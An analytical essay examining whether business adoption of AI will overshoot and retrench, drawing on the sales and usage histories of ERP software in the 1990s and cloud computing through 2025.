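# Whether Business Adoption of AI Will Overshoot and Retrench Like ERP and Cloud Computing

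## The question, the three technologies and the argument from precedent

Enterprise AI is the artificial intelligence that organisations pay for or use in their work. It includes AI models, assistants that answer questions and draft text, and agents that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, with or without human supervision. Companies are buying it quickly, but many of their projects disappoint, and in 2026 some of the heaviest users began to ration it.

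Enterprise resource planning (ERP) software spread through large companies in the 1990s, and cloud computing followed in the 2000s and 2010s. On one reading of that history, companies bought too much too early, found the returns poor, cut back, and only later settled on profitable uses. If enterprise AI takes the same course, it will reach deep into the economy later than many forecasters expect, and legislatures, regulators and standards bodies will have more time to prepare. Whether this argument holds depends partly on what companies bought in each case and on what counts as cutting back.

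### What companies buy and how they pay

Before ERP, a large company kept its records in dozens or even hundreds of separate computer systems, each belonging to a factory, department or region. ERP puts finance, stock, production, sales and personnel on one shared database. Davenport (1998), in *Putting the Enterprise into the Enterprise System*, gives the example of a sales representative in Paris for an American computer maker. The representative types in what a customer wants, and the software produces a contract in French with a price and delivery date. When the customer accepts, the same software checks the customer's credit, books the shipment, reserves materials, orders parts, schedules assembly in Taiwan, credits the representative's commission and updates the company's accounts.

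Before ERP, companies chose software that suited the way they worked, or rewrote it until it did. With ERP, they mostly had to change the business to fit the software. They could make some adjustments to the software. R/3, the dominant package, from the German company SAP, had more than 3,000 tables of settings, and Dell spent over a year working through them.

An ERP buyer therefore spent more on installation than on the software licence. *Investment in Enterprise Resource Planning* (Hitt, Wu and Zhou, 2002), a study of SAP's customers in the United States, describes a basic licence fee up front plus a charge for "seats", the number of people who could use the system at one time. A typical installation cost about $15 million, and about 60 per cent of that went on setting up and customising the software, which companies usually hired outside consultants to do. Installation took 21 months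 on average, and benefits began after 31 months. Davenport put the investment for large companies at anywhere from $50 million to more than $500 million. Companies spent most of this money before the system produced any benefit, and they could not recover it by switching the system off.

Cloud computing replaces much of that outlay with rent. Suppliers provide computing, storage and software over the internet, and customers pay by use or by subscription. Mell and Grance (2011) wrote the standard definition, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By this definition, suppliers meter each customer's use and typically charge for it, and customers can add or release capacity as their needs change. Customers can rent at three levels: bare processing, storage and networks on which they run whatever they like; a managed environment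 for their own programs; or a finished application, such as email in a web browser.

The NIST definition also covers "private clouds", which serve a single organisation and may be located on its premises. A company that moves its work from rented machines back to its own, which the industry calls repatriation, can therefore remain a cloud user in NIST's sense. Only rented cloud matters for a question about overspending on suppliers, because repatriation might otherwise never show up as a reduction in cloud use.

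Suppliers of enterprise AI often charge both per seat and for usage, which they measure in tokens, small units of text that are often a word or part of one. Under the terms in *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, charges customers an annual fee for each seat. The fee covers only access, and every token costs extra. Customers who sign up without a salesperson cannot drop seats during the year, but they can set spending limits for the whole organisation and for each user, and usage stops when a limit is reached.

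Flat fees were common until agents made them expensive for suppliers. GitHub (2026), which sells the coding assistant Copilot, said that a quick question and an autonomous coding session of several hours could cost a customer the same, and that it had been absorbing much of the cost of the heavier use. From June 1, 2026, it kept the business plan at $19 a month per user but turned the fee into an allowance for $19 worth of AI use. A company that uses up its pooled allowance can pay for more or stop.

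Flat fees had been much cheaper than metered rates. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the software developer Willison (2026) calculated that 30 days of his own use would have cost about $2,180 at metered rates, compared with the $200 he paid for two personal subscriptions. He had assumed that big companies got similar discounts. But he found that by April 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were charging business customers the metered price for their coding agents, and that some of Anthropic's existing customers were learning of the change only when they renewed.

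### How technologies spread

Economists call the spread of a technology among its possible users diffusion. A graph of the number of users over time is usually a stretched S, which rises slowly at first, then steeply, and levels off as the supply of new users runs out. Zvi Griliches observed this shape in his 1957 study of hybrid corn, as did Edwin Mansfield in the coal, steel, brewing and railway industries.

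Hall and Khan (2003), in *Adoption of New Technology*, set out two leading explanations for the S-shaped curve of adoption. The first is that firms differ in how much they stand to gain. A few gain a lot, most gain a moderate amount and a few gain little, so as the price steadily falls, a few firms adopt first, then most, then the rest. The second, which works even if all firms are alike, is that firms learn about the technology from one another, much as people catch a disease. Adoption is slow at first because there are few adopters to learn from, and it slows again at the end because few firms are left to hear about the technology. The curve can also level off well before every firm has adopted.

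The S-shape is based on the idea that firms keep the technologies they adopt. Hall and Khan called adoption "usually an absorbing state", because economists rarely see firms abandon a new technology for an old one. They explain that a firm bears most of the costs at the start, in equipment and learning, and collects the benefits for years afterwards. If it abandons the technology, it loses the benefits without recovering the costs. For the same reason, a firm that is unsure of the benefits does well to wait until they look comfortably larger than the costs.

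The claim that companies overshoot and retrench conflicts, at least in part, with the view that adoption is absorbing, meaning that companies do not abandon a technology once they have adopted it. Retrenchment is more plausible for a metered technology than for ERP. Hall and Khan allowed for continuing fees, but supposed that these would typically be much smaller than the initial cost. For a company that pays for AI by the token and has changed little else about its work, the continuing fees are larger than the initial cost, and it can stop at any time with little loss. A company that has retrained its staff and rebuilt its procedures around AI has sunk costs, as it would with ERP, even though it rents the software.

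How customers pay also affects what a supplier's sales figures show. Suppose a hundred firms each buy a one-off software licence over six years (5 in the first year, then 15, 30, 30, 15 and 5) and all keep using the software. Between the fourth and fifth years, licence sales halve, but the number of users rises from 80 to 95. A supplier renting out the same software at a constant fee would report 19 per cent growth. Licence sales depend on how many firms adopt each year, which is the slope of the S-curve, while rental income depends on the total number of users, which is its height. So the fall in ERP sales in 1999 does not by itself show that any company used ERP less.

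The adoption rate is a poor guide to how much firms use a technology. It is the share of firms that use the technology at all, under a stated definition and period. Intensity is how much an adopting firm uses or spends, for example its AI spending per employee per month. *Inter- and intra-firm effects in the diffusion of new process technology* (Battisti and Stoneman, 2003) studied computer-controlled machine tools in British metalworking and engineering. It showed that many years after the tools arrived, most firms could be using them while only a small share of the industry's output came from them. Use within firms tended to lag behind the spread across firms throughout.

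Both quantities have been rising for at least one AI product. Chatterji, Holtz and Rakholia (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, examined account records up to March 2026 for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to organisations, and found that growth came from both new firms and heavier use by existing customers. Use looks thin elsewhere. Damon A. (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, cites data from ActivTrak, a seller of workplace-monitoring software, in which 57 per cent of AI users spent under 1 per cent of their working hours in AI tools, or less than 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. Time spent in a tool is a doubtful measure of use once agents work unattended, but these figures suggest that the number of users alone can be a poor guide to how much they use AI.

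A simple identity keeps these quantities apart:

spending = number of firms × adoption rate × average use per adopting firm × price per unit of use

A fall in any of the four terms can reduce spending, but only the adoption rate and average use are relevant to whether companies are turning away from the technology.

### Overshoot and retrenchment

Overshoot is adoption or spending above the level that buyers keep up once they have seen the returns, with spending measured at constant prices. Retrenchment is a sustained fall in adoption or use after a peak. Nobody can be certain of overshoot at the time, because it depends on what buyers do later, but people with good figures on use can see retrenchment as it happens.

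A firm can overshoot without retrenching, or retrench without having overshot. A firm that cuts its use of a profitable tool because a recession has left it without cash has retrenched but did not overshoot. A firm that bought 1,000 seats, never had more than 300 users and then cancels the other 700 has overshot in its spending, but its use has not fallen.

Several other events look like retrenchment in a headline. Slower growth is one example. Use that doubles in one year and rises by a fifth in the next is still rising, and every S-curve includes such a slowdown. Use also dips when staff go on holiday and may jump when departments spend the last of a yearly budget, so a fall counts as retrenchment only if it persists in comparisons with the same months of the previous year. Suppliers' share prices are less direct evidence of use because they reflect investors' expectations of future profits.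 They can drop because interest rates rise or a competitor appears, even while customers use the product more than ever.

Unit prices cause the most confusion with AI because some are rising while others fall. Willison noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, and that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as its predecessor after adjusting for a new way of dividing text into tokens. A company that switched to the new models could therefore pay much more for the same work. In *The Era of Affordable AI Is Over. What Comes Next?*, the trade publication Built In described unit prices as falling, but reported that agents use so many more tokens per task than chat tools that costs rise anyway. Both accounts can be true if older models get cheaper while the newest get more expensive. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of use,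 because they fall when a model does the same work with fewer tokens.

Three invented firms show how the definitions apply. The first firm's AI bill falls from $1 million a year to $500,000 because its supplier has halved the price of a token. Its staff do the same work with the same tools. Only the price has changed, so this is neither overshoot nor retrenchment. If the bill had fallen to $400,000, use would have dropped by a fifth, and if that drop lasted it would count as retrenchment.

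Another firm runs ten pilots, or small trials, with 20 employees in each. It closes nine and extends the tenth to 1,000 people. Nine out of ten projects have failed, but the firm has not retrenched, because the number of users has risen from 200 to 1,000. It has not overshot either, unless it spent more on the nine than a fair trial required, because pilots are meant for trying things and dropping most of them. A failure rate alone cannot show whether a firm has retrenched, since the rate would still have been 90 per cent if the tenth pilot had grown to only 100 people and total use had halved.

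The hardest case to classify is a firm that keeps paying for licences nobody uses. A survey of purchases will count it as an adopter, and its spending will show no decline. If employees once used the licences and then stopped, the firm has retrenched in its use but not in its spending. If nobody ever used them, there was no use to cut back. Whether the firm has overshot depends on what its manager does after learning of the waste. Cancelling at the next renewal shows that the firm had already overshot. But if the manager knowingly renews the idle seats, perhaps to keep a discount, the spending may be wasteful but doesn't meet the definition of overshoot. Metered billing makes this case rarer in AI than it was under flat fees, because an idle seat on a plan like Anthropic's incurs no token charges, though the firm still pays the seat fee.

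### The argument in five premises

With the terms fixed, the argument from precedent runs as follows.

1. ERP and cloud computing overshot and then retrenched.
2. Enterprise AI shows the same signs.
3. Enterprise AI resembles ERP and cloud computing in the respects that mattered to their course.
4. Companies will therefore deploy AI more slowly than leading forecasts say.
5. Slower deployment gives governance institutions more time.

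The argument treats ERP and cloud computing as a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. This class has only two cases, and they may differ, since businesses could have cut back on one technology while adoption of the other only grew more slowly. Whether premise 1 is true depends on the historical record of these two technologies, not on AI.

Premise 2 concerns the present, and the evidence for it includes limits on employees' AI use. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports such limits at Meta, Uber and AT&T, and Bloomberg's *Apple Cuts Employee Budgets For AI Usage in Move to Reduce Spending* (2026) reports that Apple cut some engineers' daily allowance from $300 to $200. A cap restricts only people who would otherwise exceed it, so total use may keep growing, but a cap may also be the first step of a retreat.

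Premise 3 can fail even if both histories and present signs match, because similar symptoms can have different causes. An ERP project might disappoint because a company had to reorganise itself around rigid software, while an AI project might disappoint because the model was not yet good enough. A better model could fix that without the company doing anything.

Premise 4 adds a claim about forecasts. If a forecaster has already allowed for disappointments and delays, the precedents give no reason to lower the forecast. Overshoot also means that early deployment runs ahead of what the returns support, and a short retrenchment might leave the later path almost unchanged. Premise 4 could be true even if the precedents were worthless, for instance because firms need years to redesign work around any new tool.

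Premise 5 depends on governance time, which is the interval between the date a rule or safeguard takes effect and the date the harm it addresses becomes serious. The interval is negative if the rule comes too late. Suppose a rule would take effect in 2029 and the harm would become serious in 2030, so that governance time is one year. If slower deployment postpones the harm to 2033, but lawmakers feel less urgency and postpone the rule to 2032, governance time is still one year. Slower business adoption may not delay some harms at all, since a criminal with access to a capable model can use it before the rest of the economy does.

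## How ERP sales boomed, fell in 1999 and recovered

Sales of ERP software rose quickly from 1993 to 1998, fell in 1999 and recovered in 2000. Licence sales fell again from 2001. Under Premise 1 of the argument from precedent, this is overshoot followed by retrenchment. But companies can buy fewer licences without using the software less, so what they did with the software they owned also matters.

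### The boom of the 1990s

Sales at SAP, the largest supplier, rose from less than $500 million in 1992 to about $3.3 billion in 1997, according to Davenport. Some rivals grew faster. Mendelson (2000), in *ERP Overview*, reports that PeopleSoft's revenue rose from $32 million in 1992 to $1.3 billion in 1998, while that of the Dutch supplier Baan rose from $47 million to $736 million. The ERP market grew by 30 to 50 per cent a year, and by 1998 more than 20,000 firms were buying ERP systems.

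Companies bought ERP mainly for its integrated records, and once one large company in an industry had them, its competitors often felt obliged to follow. Some European companies also needed software that could handle the euro. The most urgent reason to buy was the Year 2000 problem, or Y2K. Many older programs stored a year as two digits and could not tell 2000 from 1900. A company could either pay programmers to repair them or install ERP in their place before the deadline.

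### What the market figures measure

The research firms AMR Research and Gartner published very different figures for the size of the ERP market. AMR put it at $16.6 billion in 1998, up 39 per cent on 1997, according to ITWeb's *AMR Research Predicts ERP Market Will Reach $66.6 Billion by 2003* (1999). Gartner put it at $7.0 billion in 1998, $6.3 billion in 1999 and $7.7 billion in 2000, according to figures printed in the finance magazine CFO in 2001.

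AMR counted all the revenue of the companies that sold ERP, including maintenance contracts, consulting, training and products other than ERP. *ERP and Hosting Vendors Spur Market Shifts* (Beasty, 2005) reported that core ERP made up 87 per cent of these companies' revenue in 2000 and 75 per cent in 2004.

Although CFO called Gartner's figures total sales, they more likely count new licences. They look too small to be total sales, since by AMR's count the five largest suppliers alone took in about $10.1 billion in 1998. Licences made up 44 per cent of PeopleSoft's 1998 revenue, according to its accounts for 2002, and Gartner's $7.0 billion is a similar share, 42 per cent, of AMR's total.

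Licence revenue tracks new buying. Customers pay for maintenance, meaning support and updates, every year, so maintenance revenue is a closer measure of how much software is still in use.

On Gartner's figures, sales fell 10 per cent in 1999 and rose 22 per cent in 2000, to above their 1998 level. The recovery was short. Bekker (2003), in *ERP Market Revenues Declined in 2002*, gave Gartner's figures for new licences as $5.5 billion in 2001 and $5.0 billion in 2002. Gartner had probably changed its definition between the two sets of figures, because a drop from $7.7 billion in 2000 to $5.5 billion in 2001 is hard to reconcile with PeopleSoft's licence revenue, which rose 30 per cent in 2001. Hamerman and Miller (2004), in *ERP Applications*, a study for the research firm Forrester, found a smaller decline, from a peak of $6.1 billion in 2000 to $5.3 billion in 2002.

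AMR's broader measure of suppliers' revenue shows a plateau. AMR estimated revenue at $21 billion in 2002 (The Wise Marketer) and a year later projected $20.6 billion for 2003 (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, *Enterprise Apps Set for "Modest" Growth*, 2003). Revenue then grew 14 per cent in 2004, although Rossi's *ERP market growth falls back* attributed six or seven percentage points of that to currency movements. AMR put 2005 revenue at $25.4 billion (Baseline, 2006).

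| Year | AMR: all revenue of ERP suppliers ($bn) | Gartner, as printed in 2001 ($bn) | Gartner: new licences, as printed in 2003 ($bn) | Forrester: licences ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 16.6 | 7.0 | – | – |
| 1999 | – | 6.3 | – | – |
| 2000 | – | 7.7 | – | 6.1 |
| 2001 | – | – | 5.5 | – |
| 2002 | 21 | – | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2003 | 20.6 (projected) | – | – | 5.4 |
| 2004 | about 23.6 (implied by the 2005 forecast) | – | – | – |
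| 2005 | 25.4 | – | – | – |
| 2006 | 29 (forecast) | – | – | – |

### What happened to the suppliers

PeopleSoft's licence revenue halved, from $664 million in 1998 to $340 million in 1999. Revenue from services such as maintenance, consulting and training rose from $840 million to $1,106 million, so total revenue fell by only 2 per cent. In the second quarter of 1999, licence revenue was 61 per cent lower than a year earlier. PeopleSoft's *Form 10-Q* (1999), a quarterly filing for investors, attributed this to an industry-wide slowdown, partly due to Year 2000 projects. The company had already cut about 430 jobs, or 6 per cent of its staff. Its net loss of $178 million for 1999 is a poor guide to demand because it took a $176 million charge for setting up a separate company to develop software.

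J.D. Edwards, another of the five largest suppliers, lost $39.2 million in its 1999 financial year on sales of $944 million. It lost $15.4 million more the next year, even though its sales reached a record $1 billion.

Baan did far worse, and its troubles began before the market fell. From October 1998 it had accounting irregularities and repeated changes of chief executive. After seven losing quarters in a row, it agreed to sell itself to Invensys, a British engineering group, for $709 million, according to CNNfn's *Invensys to buy Baan* (2000). The offer was about 6 per cent of Baan's peak share price, and Invensys planned to cut 1,000 jobs. Three years later Invensys sold the business for $135 million, according to The Register's *Invensys sells Baan to US investment firms* (2003).

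The two biggest suppliers kept growing in 1999. SAP's revenue rose 14 per cent, according to Accountancy Age's *The Big Five of the ERP world have hit a rocky patch*, and Oracle's ERP revenue rose too. Even so, headlines that year suggested ERP was dying. InformationWeek ran "ERP's Fight for Life" in April, and The Economist ran "ERP R.I.P." in June. *Enterprise Resource Planning* (2000), an introduction to a set of papers in the computing journal Communications of the ACM, called the news of ERP's death premature. Mid-sized companies were only beginning to buy, as were companies in India, Brazil and China.

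### Why sales fell

Y2K first raised ERP sales and then depressed them. Companies with faulty old systems hurried to replace them in 1997 and 1998. In 1999 many declared a "Y2K lockdown" and refused to buy new financial software until after the date change. Executives wanted what ERP offered but thought it safer by then to repair the systems they had, according to *ERP Vendors Hype Up Y2K Concerns* (Marion, 1999). Early in 2000 a Gartner analyst told *CFO* magazine that the number of new ERP deals was down 70 per cent on 1998, mainly because of Y2K. This is hard to reconcile with Gartner's figure of a 10 per cent fall in sales, unless existing customers were buying much more.

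Neither buying early because of Y2K nor postponing a purchase amounts to overshoot, because both change only when companies buy. Suppose a company would have replaced its accounting system in 2001 but did so in 1998 because of the date problem. Sales are higher in 1998 and lower in 2001, but the number of users from 2001 onwards is the same as it would have been anyway. Similarly, if a company postpones a purchase from 1999 to 2000, the number of users from 2000 onwards is unchanged. The rebound in 2000 fits this explanation well. Changes in timing can't fully explain the decline after 2000, although purchases brought forward because of Y2K may have contributed to it.

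One explanation for the fall is that the largest customers had already bought ERP. If so, the slowdown reflected a saturated market rather than an overshoot. Mendelson estimated that ERP had reached about half of the potential large-company market by 1999. On a symmetrical S-curve, the number of new adopters each year peaks at the halfway point, so licence sales to large companies would have begun to fall around then even without Y2K. Some industries still had room to grow, as Mendelson put penetration at over 40 per cent in electronics but only 5 to 10 per cent in the car industry. By 2004, however, Hamerman and Miller found that most large companies and government bodies had committed to at least one supplier, and that the large suppliers earned most of their licence revenue from existing customers.

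Buyers' bad experiences with ERP come closer to showing overshoot. Jennifer Chew, an analyst at Forrester, told CFO in 2001 that the rush to meet the deadline had produced many poorly designed installations, and that companies were reluctant to start anything new until they had fixed them. Delaying an add-on until the main system works is only careful, but Chew also said that in the 1990s "people were implementing systems because other people were doing it". Some of those buyers would presumably have spent less had they known the results.

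There is some direct evidence that companies bought too much. CRN's *ERP Market*, a 2003 trade press article, reported that many had relied on mistaken forecasts during the boom and bought far more capacity than they needed. siliconindia described large quantities of enterprise software that buyers had never installed, and cited a Forrester estimate that 12 per cent of technology purchases in 2000 were overspending. That estimate covers all hardware, software and services, so it does not show how much was overspent on ERP. Some of the idle software was delayed rather than wasted. In 2003 an AMR analyst spoke of a "Y2K hangover", in which companies were still trying to install systems they had bought in the late 1990s.

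The recession that began in 2001 cut technology budgets generally. PeopleSoft's licence revenue fell 18 per cent in 2002, which the company blamed mainly on the global downturn. According to Gartner, new licences for customer relationship management software, which companies use to run sales and customer service, fell 25 per cent that year, compared with 9 per cent for ERP. Disappointment with ERP in particular would not explain why licences for a different product fell further, though Gartner thought that software which had failed to meet expectations had made buyers more cautious.

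Some companies overspent on ERP licences, but nobody seems to have measured by how much. Y2K, the recession and a maturing market could account for most of the fall in sales even without that overspending.

### Did anyone take ERP out?

If companies had retrenched in their use of ERP, some would have switched their systems off and gone back to separate programs, or at least moved much of their work out of ERP. No survey appears to have counted such removals, but most of the indirect evidence suggests that companies kept their ERP systems.

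The number of customers receiving support from PeopleSoft rose 24 per cent, from about 2,545 in June 1998 to 3,150 in June 1999, even though its licence sales collapsed that year. This is a net figure, so some customers may have left, but more joined. PeopleSoft's maintenance revenue grew by $95 million in 2001 and $105 million in 2002, which the company attributed to growth in the number of installed applications. Across the industry, Hamerman and Miller put maintenance revenue at $5.8 billion in 2002 and $6.6 billion in 2003. Part of that increase came from higher fees, and a company can pay for maintenance on software that few of its employees use. Still, a rise of 13 per cent in one year would have been unlikely if many companies had been removing their software.

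Baan's customers had the best reason to leave, since their supplier was close to failure. Greenemeier (1999), in *The Great ERP Scare*, reported that Baan's licence revenue fell 30 per cent in the first quarter of 1999, while maintenance and services grew from 48 to 63 per cent of its revenue. Phillips Plastics had spent three years installing Baan's software, and one of its managers told Computerworld that the company did not want to go through another implementation (*Invensys vows to go ahead with buyout of Baan*). According to Baseline, the furniture maker Herman Miller bought rights to the source code so that it could keep running its version of Baan without relying on the supplier's updates. These are individual cases, and journalists covering Baan's customers would naturally meet those who had stayed, but the cases fit Hall and Khan's view that firms rarely abandon what they have adopted.

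Companies did shut down some ERP systems. Hamerman and Miller found large companies switching from several ERP suppliers to one, and merging the separate copies of the software that their plants and divisions ran. A company that closes five installations and moves everyone to a sixth has removed five systems without using ERP any less. Other companies gave up before a system was fully in use. Dell, for instance, licensed SAP's software and then found that it did not suit the company's decentralised management. Such purchases can be overshoot in spending, but these companies had little or no established use to cut back.

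Premise 1 therefore holds only partly for ERP. Companies cut their purchases, and some had bought too much, but there is little sign of a sustained fall in use.

### The forecast of $66.6 billion

In May 1999 AMR forecast that ERP suppliers' revenue would reach $66.6 billion by 2003. The arithmetic is five years of growth at 32 per cent from the 1998 figure:

16.6 × 1.32⁵ ≈ 66.5

In the middle of 2003, AMR projected revenue of $20.6 billion for that year. The earlier forecast was more than three times that amount. Revenue had grown by about 4 per cent a year since 1998, and including the 2005 figure of $25.4 billion raises the average only to about 6 per cent. These rates overstate the growth of ERP itself, because suppliers were selling more of other things. If core ERP had the same 87 per cent share of revenue in 1998 as in 2000, it grew from about $14.4 billion in 1998 to $17.7 billion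 in 2004, or 3.5 per cent a year.

AMR knew in May 1999 that licence sales had slowed considerably. It expected total growth of 22 per cent that year, which would have brought revenue to about $20.3 billion. To reach $66.6 billion, the market then needed to grow by nearly 35 per cent a year for the next four years. AMR therefore saw the slowdown as temporary and expected growth to return almost to its 1998 rate.

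AMR's reasons were sensible. Only a small share of employees used ERP in the companies that had it, suppliers were moving into retail, banking and insurance, and the end of Y2K work would free up budgets. Suppliers did widen their range, but this brought in far less revenue than AMR expected.

The 1999 slump explains only part of the error. If AMR had assumed no growth in 1999 and 32 per cent a year afterwards, it would have forecast $50 billion, still more than double the actual figure. A forecast that revenue would stay at its 1998 level would have been only about 19 per cent too low in 2003.

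Within about a year, AMR stopped expecting rapid growth in ERP but still expected it in other business software. In June 2000 it predicted that sales of ERP suites would slow significantly (Computerworld, 2000). It also expected sales of software for managing supply chains and customer relationships to grow by 35 to 40 per cent a year, to a combined total of more than $40 billion by 2004. By June 2003 it had cut its 2004 estimate for those two markets to under $17 billion.

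Forecasts made after the slump were closer, and some were too low. In 2002 AMR predicted that ERP suppliers' revenue would reach $31 billion in 2006, and in 2006 it expected $29 billion. It forecast 3 per cent growth for 2005, but its later figures imply roughly 8 per cent. In 2004 Hamerman and Miller expected a mature market to grow slowly to $20.9 billion by 2007. In 2008 Forrester estimated the market at about $38 billion, growing by 6.9 per cent a year, although a wider definition may explain some of the difference.

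## How cloud adoption grew and how much of it was reversed

Suppliers' cloud revenue and the share of firms that pay for cloud services kept rising from year to year, although revenue growth slowed sharply in 2022 and 2023 and many companies say they are moving work back to their own machines. Unlike ERP buyers, cloud customers can hand back capacity and stop paying for it, so widespread disappointment with the cloud should have shown up quickly in suppliers' revenue.

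### Adoption in official surveys

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), began renting out storage in March 2006 and computing power that August. The best official record of cloud adoption since then is a survey of firms with at least ten employees by Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. Eurostat's *Cloud computing services used by more than one out of four enterprises* (2018) gives the figure for 2018. ECO News' *35% of Portuguese companies use cloud services* (2021) gives Eurostat's figures for 2016, 2020 and 2021, and Cyprus Mail (2026) gives those for 2014, 2023 and 2025.

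| Year | EU firms that buy cloud services (%) |
|---|---|
| 2014 | 17.8 |
| 2016 | 19 |
| 2018 | 26 (including the United Kingdom) |
| 2020 | 36 |
| 2021 | 42 |
| 2023 | 45.3 |
| 2025 | 52.7 |

British firms raised the 2018 average slightly, so that figure is not fully comparable with the others. If adoption rose at a steady rate between surveys, it passed 20 per cent of these firms in 2016, about ten years after AWS launched, and 50 per cent eight years later, in 2024.

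The share of EU enterprises using cloud services rose from each survey to the next, though by less than two percentage points a year from 2021 to 2023. The share fell slightly in a few countries. In Cyprus it fell from 52.9 per cent in 2023 to 51.4 per cent in 2025. In Finland it was 81 per cent in 2022, according to Statistics Finland's *Cloud services were used by 81 per cent of enterprises in 2022*, and 79 per cent in Eurostat's 2025 survey. Differences this small could come from sampling, and adoption in Finland seems to have levelled off near saturation rather than reversed.

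Large firms adopted cloud computing first. Among those with 250 or more employees, the share using it rose from about 35 per cent in 2014 to 56 per cent in 2018. By 2025 it was 85 per cent, compared with 52 per cent of small and medium-sized firms, according to Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026).

Much of this use is light. In 2025, 85 per cent of the firms that bought cloud services used them for email, while only 28 per cent rented computing power and 30 per cent ran ERP software in the cloud, according to BTA's *Bulgaria Records Lowest Share of Enterprises Using Paid Cloud Computing Services*. The share of all firms renting computing power rose from about 6 per cent in 2018 to 15 per cent in 2025, so cloud use was becoming more intensive as well as more common.

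The United States has no comparable series, and its figures depend heavily on the question asked. In its survey for 2017, the Census Bureau asked firms about services including file sharing, billing and data storage. *Digitalization, Cloud Computing, and Innovation in U.S. Businesses* (2022), a working paper that draws on this survey, cites an estimate that 54 per cent of firms bought at least one of these services. In a breakdown by size from NCSES, the US government's centre for science and engineering statistics, the share ranges from 41 per cent of firms with one to four employees to 63 per cent of those with 100 to 249. Since most American firms are very small, these figures imply an overall share below half.

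The next survey asked a narrower question, about cloud use between 2016 and 2018, and 34 per cent of firms reported using it. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that these firms nevertheless employed 61.8 per cent of workers. In a later survey, 40 per cent of firms using the cloud had adopted it between 2016 and 2020 (Census Bureau, 2025).

### The slowdown of 2022 and 2023

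Cloud suppliers grew very fast during the pandemic. BCG's *Cloud Cover* put the combined growth of the three largest, AWS, Microsoft and Google, at about 40 per cent a year in mid-2021 and about 28 per cent in the third quarter of 2022. The companies' own results for April to June, compared with the same quarter a year earlier, show the slowdown and the recovery.

| April to June | AWS (%) | Microsoft Azure (%) | Google Cloud (%) |
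|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 51 | 54 |
| 2022 | 33 | 40 | 36 |
| 2023 | 12 | 26 | 28 |
| 2024 | 19 | 29 | 29 |
| 2025 | 17 | 39 | 32 |

Growth slowed most at AWS. Fortune (2023) reported that its growth rate had fallen for six quarters in a row by mid-2023. Across all suppliers, customers still spent $65 billion on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2023, 18 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the market analysts Synergy Research.

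None of the three suppliers' cloud revenue fell year on year. The closest any came to a decline was a quarterly dip at AWS, from $21.38 billion in the last quarter of 2022 to $21.35 billion in the first quarter of 2023. The later quarter was two days shorter, so revenue per day rose by about 2 per cent.

In Amazon's letter to shareholders for 2022, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, blamed the slowdown on customers' caution in an uncertain economy and said that AWS's sales and support teams were spending much of their time helping customers cut their bills. According to the letter for 2023, customers moved work to AWS's own Graviton chips, which did about 40 per cent more for the money than rival chips, and used software that shifted rarely used files to cheaper storage. Some signed up to "Savings Plans", which offer lower prices in exchange for longer commitments.

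All of these measures cut the cost of doing the same work, so they are closer to a fall in price than to a fall in use. A customer who signs a longer contract to get a discount is staying with the provider. But customers who gave back machines they did not need had overshot in their spending, even if they lost no useful work. Amazon did not publish how much of the saving came from cheaper services and how much from returned capacity.

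New business hid some of the cuts. On an earnings call in August 2023, Jassy argued that AWS could not have grown by more than 10 per cent amid so much trimming unless it was adding many new customers and workloads (the programs and data that customers run on its machines) (Insider Monkey, *Q2 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). Jassy had good reason to present the slowdown favourably, but the arithmetic is sound. If existing customers had cut their bills by 10 per cent, new work would have had to add 22 per cent of the earlier revenue for the total to rise by 12 per cent. Growth in total revenue can therefore rule out a general retreat, but not cutbacks by many individual customers.

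Jassy wrote that by the end of 2023 the trimming was easing and customers were renewing for larger amounts and longer periods. AWS's revenue grew 29 per cent in 2022 and 13 per cent in 2023, when it reached $91 billion.

Some of the later recovery came from AI. Microsoft attributed about 8 of Azure's 29 percentage points of growth in the June quarter of 2024 to AI services. Without them, Azure would have grown about 21 per cent, more slowly than in 2023. Demand for ordinary cloud services had not returned to its earlier pace, at least at Microsoft, so the cloud's recovery is weak evidence that a technology regains its growth after a slowdown without help from a newer one.

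### Plans to leave and actual departures

Surveys about repatriation give a very different impression from the revenue figures. In surveys by the bank Barclays, the share of chief information officers planning to move any work back from the public cloud rose from 43 per cent in late 2020 to 83 per cent in 2024 (Kinney, 2024, *Survey says*). Channelnomics' *Breaking Down the 83% Public Cloud Repatriation Number* called the 83 per cent figure both real and misleading.

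The share of companies planning to move work out of the cloud is a misleading measure of how much adoption was reversed, because it counts a company the same whether it plans to move a little or a lot. Suppose a company runs 200 programs in the public cloud, moves 5 of them back to its own servers and starts 20 new ones in the cloud. It has repatriated work, but it now runs 215 programs in the cloud.

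Surveys that ask how much companies will move back give far smaller numbers. Node4, a British company that sells hosting and other technology services, surveyed 601 executives at mid-sized firms. ITPro's *Enterprises are keen on cloud repatriation* reports that 97 per cent planned to move something back, but about half of the firms planned to move only a few programs, 43 per cent a "significant" number and 5 per cent everything. The market research firm IDC found that 8 to 9 per cent of companies planned a full withdrawal.

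Even these figures describe plans rather than completed moves. If 9 per cent of customers, with average bills, had left at once in 2023, the market's growth of 18 per cent a year would have replaced their spending in about six months. Earlier plans to leave also had little visible effect on revenue. In a 2021 survey by S&P Global, half of the organisations that had their own data centres or rented space in someone else's said they were likely to move work out of the public cloud within a year, yet AWS's revenue grew 29 per cent in 2022.

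Some surveys ask what companies have already done. APMdigest's *Nine in Ten Enterprises Plan Cloud Data Repatriation amid Rising Cloud Costs* reports that 75 per cent of senior technology managers surveyed said their organisations had moved at least some work back from the cloud in the previous 24 months. Cloudian, which commissioned the survey, sells storage systems that companies run on site. Virtualization Review (2026) reported in August that two-thirds of 1,500 technology specialists had moved AI work out of public clouds, though 29 per cent of the same group expected to spend more on the cloud over the next two years. That survey came from Cloudera, whose data software runs both in public clouds and on customers' own machines.

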